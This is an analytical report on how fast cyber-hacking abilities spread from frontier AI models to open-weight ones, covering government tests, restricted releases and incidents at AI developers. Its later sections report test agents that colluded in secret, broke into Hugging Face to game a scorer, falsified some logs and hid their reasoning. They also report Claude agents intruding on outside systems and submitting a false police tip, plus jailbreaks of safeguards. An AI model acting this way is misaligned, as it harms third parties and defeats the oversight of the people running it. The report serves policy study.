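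American evaluators at CAISI reached a compatible but less precise conclusion. They judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still well below the best closed American models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* reported that gap for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. Hacking ability therefore seems to take a few months longer to spread than general ability.

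Attackers care about a model's safeguards and price as well as its capability. A criminal may get more use from a weaker model that complies than from a stronger one that refuses, and AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some tasks but complied after AISI repeated the request a few times. A long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. V4 Pro got less far on the range, but for some attacks, many cheap attempts may do more damage than a single better one.

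Models that run on cheap hardware take longer to catch up. In a 2025 result reported in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier's performance within a year. The extra delay gives little protection against anyone who can rent a server to run a larger model. AISI warns against applying its findings to other kinds of capability, so they don't show how quickly help with biological weapons, for example, would spread.

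### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data

A follower can also hold back a dangerous ability on purpose. While training K3.1 Pro, Moonshot noticed that the model was steadily improving at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Maier's summary of the company's announcement, Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to publish but kept the general coding tasks.

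It then compared this version with one trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system's core. A model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores:

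| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Moonshot's cuts made the model fail about twice as often, but they undid only a sixth of its improvement over K3. Most of the remaining improvement probably came from general coding practice, since understanding a program well enough to repair it is close to knowing how to break it. Buyers of a coding model want that understanding, so removing it would hurt sales. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further on security data and perhaps recover what Moonshot removed.

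Moonshot said it didn't want an open release to extend what AI can do in cyberattacks, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that capabilities should spread gradually and that open models help defenders, for instance by checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Maier takes the argument seriously but points out that it rests on an internal test that outsiders can't check.

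One follower's restraint can't achieve much while another open-weight developer scores higher on the same test, as DeepSeek did. Still, Moonshot's experiment gives other developers a way to measure what removing such data achieves. Removal could work better for biological weapons data, which may be easier than hacking data to separate from useful training material.

### Dating capabilities with cyber tests

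AISI's ranges can show when models gained particular abilities. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that on December 1 the two OpenAI models broke into the hardest of these, Zero Energy, in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders didn't deliberately plant a way in.

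*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer wouldn't necessarily get the same help. Even so, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their defenses immediately.

In July, AISI cautioned that the four-to-seven-month gap didn't show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro did so within months. On three new ranges, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, though neither could complete the hardest range. Mythos 5 dates from June, and K3.1 Pro's weights were released about five months later, in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December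 8, concludes that the gap has broadly held.

Access to Mythos 5 is restricted, while anyone can download K3.1 Pro. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. The model evidently remained very capable despite the cuts to its training data.

GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that solved Zero Energy, existed by October 23, when Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with it. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one that can solve Zero Energy should appear by about late May 2027, and perhaps by late February. It could take longer if the leaders have made an unusually large jump.

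### From a gap in points to usable time

Researchers often report a gap in index points, which doesn't show how much time defenders have. Epoch AI found that the top ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a rough conversion is

lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ 14.

A gap of 7 points then corresponds to six months. According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model was 5 points behind the best closed one on September 1, 2026, which converts to 4.3 months. Open and closed developers have both released stronger models since.

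Converting a gap in points to months can give a different result from counting the months directly. Since January 2026, the average gap has been 8 points, which converts to almost seven months at 14 points a year, but Epoch AI's direct count was four. The two can differ because scores rise in jumps. For example, if the best closed model scores 150 in January, 158 in May and 159 in September, an open-weight model that scores 151 in September is four months behind the May model, the first closed model to match it. But it is 8 points behind the best closed model, which converts to nearly seven months. Over many releases such differences should partly even out, so the leaders may also have been improving faster than 14 points a year. A cautious planner would use the four-month figure.

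Defenders can't use the whole lag as spare time. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes one month to test a new model and recognize what it can do, one month to review the results and decide who should get early access, and two months to find and repair the flaws it can exploit. Subtracting these four months from different estimates of the lag gives:

| Estimate of the lag | Lag | Time left after four months of work |
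|---|---|---|
| Raschka: Kimi K3.1 Pro on general tests, at release | 2.1 months | −1.9 months |
| Mozilla: ECI gap of 5 points, converted | 4.3 months | 0.3 months |
| AISI: Kimi K3.1 Pro on cyber ranges | about 5 months | about 1 month |
| Barry: GLM-5.3 on cyber ability | 6–7 months | 2–3 months |
| CAISI: DeepSeek V4 Pro on general tests | 8 months | 4 months |

A negative number means that outsiders get the capability before defenders have finished. For hacking, the two cyber estimates give a margin of one to three months, which a single delay could use up. A developer that tested its model and warned software makers before releasing it would gain up to two months.

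Repair times vary far more than the lag does. Web browsers are among the easiest products to repair because they update themselves. But Firefox's developers publish a fix in its source code before users receive the update, and attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. Hospital equipment and factory controls can go unrepaired for years, so their usable lead is negative by any of these estimates.

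### Building resilience instead

If every capability will spread within months, perhaps governments should focus less on containing it and more on adapting to it. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes this case in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The cost of reproducing a capability falls quickly after it first appears, so keeping it from everyone else would require increasingly intrusive control over who uses computers and for what. She calls the time before a capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer" and argues that society should use it to strengthen its defenses.

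In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that trying to stop the spread of AI leaves society fragile, because it concentrates the technology in a few companies and a single leak can then defeat the whole policy. They also doubt that a model can reliably prevent its own misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email usually lacks the information to determine whether the sender is a salesperson or a fraudster, but an email provider can check the sender's address and the links. So they would put most defenses where attacks happen, such as in email systems, and have more people working on those defenses.

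Open-weight models can be part of such a defense. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organization SaferAI, considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.

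Papadatos's objection is about speed, and a lead gives slow defenders more time. Toner's proposal itself depends on a lead, because an adaptation buffer exists only if some developer reaches a capability well before everyone else. Even a few months help if defenders can use the leading model in that time, which was the idea behind Anthropic's Project Glasswing. A government that took resilience seriously would therefore still want to know what frontier developers had built before anyone copied it.

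Frontier developers can lengthen their lead by protecting their weights from theft, looking for customers who seem to be distilling their models, and keeping their best methods secret. Governments can help by restricting chip exports. These measures all have drawbacks, though. Secrecy keeps outside researchers from checking for dangers, and limits on a model's answers annoy paying customers. A developer that just hides a model for longer extends its lead without giving defenders more time.

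In the calculation above, making repairs a month faster helps exactly as much as making the lead a month longer. In practice, faster repairs probably help more, because they also protect against a stolen model and defenders keep the benefit when the next model arrives, while a developer has to win its lead again each time. But defenders can speed up repairs only where a repair exists. If preparing for an engineered pandemic takes five years, a ten-month lead would be nearly as inadequate as a five-month one, and keeping the capability from spreading at all would matter much more.

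## Cases in which models were held back

A lead of a few months protects people only if defenders use it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a new model only to a group of software makers so that they could repair their products first. In June, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to delay others, but with much less of a plan for using the time. By December, both companies were restricting access to research findings as well as to models.

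### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, it said it had no plans to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that attackers can use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

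Project Glasswing gave the model to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. It expected other developers to have equally capable models soon, and wanted these organizations to find and fix the flaws in their software before then.

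Anthropic could do this because it didn't need anyone's agreement. If thirty companies had had a similar model in April, one would probably have sold its model to everybody, and the partners would have had no head start.

The restriction failed on the first day, apparently without much harm. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat got into the model on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used details from an earlier leak to guess where the model was. They reportedly kept using it for at least two weeks, but not for cyberattacks. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also speculated that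 China must have got in. A developer can still cut off an intruder who has used a model without stealing its weights.

### What defenders repaired

The clearest benefit is in Firefox, where Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model, according to Anthropic's May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Government systems may have benefited too. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in June that tests with the model had exposed flaws in those systems, in *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software during testing*.

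Anthropic's largest claim is that it and its roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first weeks. This is harder to check because Anthropic is withholding most of the details until users have installed the fixes, which is a sensible precaution. It also hasn't said how many of the vulnerabilities the partners repaired.

Open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain, has a better public record. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of what Mythos Preview and its other models have found there. On November 2, it showed:

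| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. The dashboard had shown 97 patches in May, according to SOFX's *Anthropic's Glasswing Uncovers 10,000 Critical Software Flaws* (2026), so they had been patching roughly 23 a week. At that rate, the other 4,458 would take almost four years. That is probably an overestimate, because some of the 3,225 reports Anthropic sent without an outside review will be false alarms, and maintainers will decide that other flaws aren't worth fixing. Still, some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

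Some of the flaws are also less serious than they first appeared. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who works for the security company VulnCheck, compared severity ratings about five months into the project. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainer of curl, a common tool for transferring data, received five findings, one of which was a real vulnerability. Garrity also noticed that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws when its detailed ledger listed 202. Someone else had already patched eighteen of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them.

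A model that anyone could buy did some of the same work faster. Anthropic says companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after it launched a security product based on that model. The companies were repairing their own code, which is easier than asking a volunteer to repair it. Open-source software seems to be short of people to check and repair flaws, and an exclusive model doesn't provide more of them.

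### How long the head start lasted

On May 11, five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI started a similar program called Daybreak, which gave approved defenders a model called GPT-5.5-Cyber. Observers disagree about whether it matched Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Anthropic's model was ever better than others at finding vulnerabilities. He offers no measurements of his own, though he is right that Anthropic had withheld the details needed to settle the question. By contrast, Zvi Mowshowitz, a reviewer quoted in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, still considered OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol weaker than Mythos.

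The end of the head start is clearer for open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 (the successor to Mythos Preview) in AISI's tests, became available to download on November 4, just under seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic says many partners had started using Mythos Preview several weeks before the announcement, so their head start was somewhat longer. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, Anthropic expected many other companies to catch up within 6 to 12 months. Moonshot caught up about five months after that publication. Two days before Kimi K3.1 Pro's release, more than 4,000 of the open-source flaws on Anthropic's dashboard still had no known patch.

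No one can observe what attackers would have done if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, so it is hard to tell whether holding it back prevented any attacks. The nearest substitute is what attackers did while GPT-5.5, which AISI also found to be a large jump, was on sale. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports about 200 vulnerabilities that attackers used within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 and 196 in the equivalent counts for the previous two years. Of the 126 flaws from Anthropic's project that had entered the public catalog of vulnerabilities by July, attackers had used one.

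Those numbers suggest that strong hacking models didn't immediately cause a wave of attacks, but they don't show that releasing Mythos Preview would have been safe. GPT-5.5 had safeguards and may have been worse at hacking, the count stops in June, and evidence of an attack often appears months later. The low number of attacks in that half-year is consistent both with Glasswing having worked and with Anthropic having exaggerated the danger.

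The restriction also put defenders who weren't invited at a disadvantage. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Glasswing, in more than 15 countries and in fields such as power, water and healthcare. In the same announcement, it said that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools available. With about 200 members, Glasswing had reached at most one in a thousand of them. It mostly left out small companies and university researchers. Konwinski says university researchers are essentially unable to use state-of-the-art systems. Some of those left out might have found flaws that the members missed.

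The initial delay has become a permanent division between customers, in which the public can buy Claude Fable 5.2 but only vetted organizations can use Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes them as the same underlying model, with safeguards in Fable that block or limit its work in risky areas. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. This arrangement gives access to far more defenders than Glasswing did, but it depends on the safeguards holding up against everyone else.

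### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a framework under which developers would let the government review their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) explains that the review focuses on hacking ability and other threats to national security. The order describes the framework as voluntary and says it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Just Security points out that the president couldn't have required licenses by executive order without a law authorizing them.

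A review before release could be quite valuable. Competitors generally can't begin distilling a model until it has customers, so a month of review shortens the developer's lead only slightly. The order also set up a clearinghouse through which the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can share software vulnerabilities and work on repairs. If reviewers passed on the vulnerabilities a new model found, defenders would have up to an extra month to fix them.

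On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone within hours.

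The two sides disagree about why this was necessary. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). He said the jailbreak made the model usable as a cyberweapon and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. More than 100 security leaders supported Anthropic's view in an open letter. According to Keeping Pace News' *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, they named GPT-5.5, other Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 as having similar abilities.

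If the letter was right, withdrawing Fable did not delay attackers, because they could have used a comparable model, which the government reportedly had no plans to restrict. If Sacks was right, the withdrawal removed a real vulnerability, but the government hasn't published the evidence that would show how serious the vulnerability was.

The legal basis was also uncertain. The Commerce Department can require an export license by sending a company a letter, with no public consultation. It had done this to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. A customer who uses a model over the internet doesn't receive its weights, and Rozenshtein notes that export law hasn't traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to change that. An essay on the Harvard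 Law Review blog raises the related problem that the letter restricted the models themselves without identifying any controlled information they had produced.

Some organizations kept the older Mythos Preview throughout. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos still had it, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had lost access. Access depended on nationality, which has little to do with how well an organization can protect people. Rozenshtein adds that locking out Anthropic's foreign employees could have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

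On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and access began returning the next day, 19 days after the letter. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, coordinate with the government on future models and limit Mythos 5 to approved US organizations, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic also blocked the jailbreak, which meant refusing some harmless requests, according to Recorded Future's *The Shift*.

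That block is the only fix publicly linked to the 19 days. During that time, defenders who had been using the models lost access to them. But the episode shows how much control a government has when the best models run on the servers of a few domestic companies. One letter affected every user in the world within hours. A similar letter to Moonshot would not have affected the copies of its models that people had already downloaded.

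### GPT-5.6 and a voluntary system

Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company didn't want government vetting of customers to become the lasting norm, but agreed because it thought this was the best way to reach a wider release.

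The delay was probably short, since Steptoe was comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's price with Fable's soon after Fable came back. It's unclear what anyone did with the time. Glasswing had a stated purpose, free use of the model and a public count of repairs, though the count was disappointing. The organizations vetted for GPT-5.6 may have tested their systems, but there is no comparable record of flaws found or fixed, so any safety benefit is unverified.

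The pressure worked because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that developers now comply with informal requests for fear of something worse, and that no sensible company will again release a frontier model without asking first. He says officials had also stopped Anthropic from expanding Glasswing. Officials can keep a model off the market without banning it by taking longer over their tests or returning a call on Monday instead of Friday, so a 30-day review could become much longer without any change in the rules.

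This is why several analysts describe the arrangement as licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued this on the day GPT-5.6 was announced, and Conner (2026) made the same argument in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare in October. The administration had reportedly finished the framework in early August but decided not to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Conner lists basic questions that remained open, such as which models the framework covers and whether a developer may also share a model with a foreign government.

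"Licensing" fairly describes the effect on OpenAI and Anthropic, but a normal license has published requirements, and an applicant can challenge a refusal. The criteria and results of the reviews are both secret, so nobody outside the government and the companies can judge whether the reviews help. Glasswing is easier to judge because an outsider can count the patches that came out of it and conclude that there were too few.

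### Restricted findings in cryptography

In December 2026, the question became whether to hold back models' discoveries rather than the models themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secure, and had told the US government about them. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency then asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

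In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026), the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They didn't announce a pause. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but outsiders can't check this while the findings are secret. It is too early to know how much time the restriction will gain.

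A joint response was easy because only two companies were involved, but a finding is harder to contain than a model. A frontier model takes up terabytes and needs expensive servers, while the idea behind an attack may fit on a few pages. Other researchers can also discover the idea independently, and they have more reason to look once they know a weakness exists.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser makes a similar point in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She argues that slowing the research would be a mistake because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. What happened with Mythos Preview supports her argument. Outsiders gained access to it on the day it was announced, and an open-weight model caught up within seven months of the announcement. She does favor careful disclosure, which also involves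 withholding some information for a while. She mainly opposes a pause, which would bind two American companies and leave everyone else free to continue.

A short head start may also help less in cryptography than it did for Firefox. Replacing a widely used encryption method can take years, because banks, governments and device makers all have to change their systems. Even then, an attacker who recorded encrypted messages before the change may be able to read them. Cryptographers, many of them at universities, are best placed to design and test the replacements, but they can't protect against a weakness they haven't been told about.

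## Incidents that began inside frontier developers

Not releasing a model keeps customers from misusing it, but the developer still trains it, tests it and often uses it. In 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organizations' computers. In the worst of these incidents, a model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage.

### The attack on Hugging Face

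In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an internal research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a software flaw to turn into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

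Some of the tasks seem to have been impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Agents that got stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research studied what the agents did next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

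OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Agents joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task.

Between July 11 and July 13, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets. They took passwords and keys, copied some private data, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's systems. They went from a single worker to that level of access in less than 13 hours. They also changed a private code repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's products. They broke into a program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used someone's account at another company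 to store what they had taken. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI's report shows that its staff had seen parts of the problem well before the attack:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team notices an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to ExploitGym but decide not to stop the test |
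| July 5 | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal server, and shut it down |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| July 19–20 | After another alert, OpenAI links the attack to its agents and tells Hugging Face |
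| July 21 | OpenAI announces its role |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI, the model's developer, did. When Hugging Face published its announcement, it didn't know which model was responsible (Willison, 2026). OpenAI says the leaders in charge of its incident response hadn't understood in early July how significant the agents' communication was.

OpenAI stopped the test on July 20, and by July 25 it had ended all training and use of the research model. It has since restricted its research computers' access to the internet and extended automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to more of its training and testing. It now expects staff to pause the work if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a severe alert. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but it doesn't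 show that the monitoring would catch a new kind of attack, which is harder to design for.

More incidents came to light in September. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported for Axios that OpenAI's agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Mills's sources said OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents, many not yet public. The total includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke bad behavior, and most of the incidents aren't known to have hurt anyone. The total is therefore a poor measure of danger, but it suggests that much of the incident record is visible only to the companies.

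### Anthropic's intrusions and a false police tip

Anthropic had similar problems on a smaller scale. On July 30, it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during three tests of their hacking ability. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts to find these cases, but the search missed a fourth, from January. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

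In all four cases, Claude was told in the test's instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the real internet. Only one agent took part each time, and it never tried to hide what it had done. The setup error doesn't fully explain the behavior, because Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Anthropic now uses a program that detects attempts to escape a test, blocks them and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

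On October 9, Anthropic published another set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and sent a sensitive form that it shouldn't have. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than the earlier intrusions.

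Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) recounts from the company's report that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up tip to a Philadelphia police tip line for unsolved murders. The model had been inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it.

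The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Anthropic told them on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent the tip, so the full delay was longer than two months. Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. The model, Haiku 4.5, was one of Anthropic's smaller models and had been on sale since 2025, so a rule covering only powerful unreleased models would have missed this case.

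### Models at work before release

Internal deployment is a developer's own use of models it hasn't released. Its staff might have such a model write code, run experiments or help train the next model. Some unreleased models are very capable.

Market competition does little to make internal deployment safer, because customers can't reject a model that isn't for sale. Competition may even encourage riskier internal use if that helps a developer do research faster than its rivals. Secret progress also makes it harder to maintain an agreement to slow down.

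Rules about release don't apply either. The US government reviews models just before release, so a model kept inside the company isn't reviewed. The export-control letter of June 2026 did cover Anthropic's foreign employees, but it restricted who could use the models, not what the models could do. California's law goes further by requiring large frontier developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, although the developers do the assessments themselves.

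Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates catastrophe as less likely from outside use than from internal use, at least for misalignment that is already known or that appears only in certain contexts. One likely reason is that an internal agent may be able to access the company's code, its servers and the training of its next model.

Many employees are worried too. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and very hard to control in internal tests. Some of the models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think these problems can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep the strongest models inside the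 companies permanently.

The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more likely to talk to a reporter. But the companies' replies don't suggest the concern is misplaced. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Keeping models in-house would reduce misuse by outsiders, but it wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

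### Does European law cover testing?

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act, restrict their sale, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

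Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to these incidents because it excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. However, this exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test becomes a real-world test once agents are breaking into real companies. The developers could answer that they had planned simulations, and that "real-world conditions" refers to trials deliberately run in the real world.

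The exemption fits OpenAI's research model best, since OpenAI never intended to sell it. It fits much less well when a developer is testing a model customers already use, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can impose conditions on a model when it goes on sale but has little power over the stage when the worst of these accidents happened. A developer could then stay outside the law for longer by releasing less.

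### Did having few developers help?

People who favor concentration can point to how thoroughly the companies could investigate. OpenAI's agents ran on its own computers, so the company had records of what they did and could shut the research model down everywhere. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20, the two companies found they were looking at the same stolen credentials and connected their investigations that day. If the attacker had been an open-weight model on a rented server, there might have been no records to compare and no way to switch off other copies.

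But this depended on good records and control of the weights more than on the number of developers. Fifty companies could keep equally good logs. Hugging Face couldn't say whose model had attacked it, even though having few developers should shorten the list of suspects. The records also had flaws. Wijk and colleagues found minor falsifications by agents in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see.

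The argument that concentration hides the danger is strongest on detection. Anthropic's January intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months, and in each case the evidence was in files that outsiders couldn't search. Outside investigators also needed the company's permission. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators say they disclosed any redaction that mattered to their conclusions, but acknowledge that they considered whether companies would invite investigators again when making some judgment calls. METR's later agreement with Anthropic allows eight weeks, with a possible extension, and lets staff share confidential information. Evaluators based permanently inside the companies could see more.

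Still, a market with many developers would also have unreleased models, possibly at companies with smaller security teams. The incidents suggest that a few large developers can correct a problem quickly once they recognize it, but don't show that large developers are better at recognizing problems.

A shared log of incidents would help to settle this. According to The Decoder, METR has called for companies to record such cases systematically and investigate the most serious in depth. If the log included who noticed each incident first and how long that took, researchers could compare how quickly large and small developers detect incidents, adjusting for how many agents each one runs. Faster detection at the large developers would support relying on a few of them. If victims and outside investigators kept finding incidents those developers had missed, that would support the view that concentration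 hides the danger.

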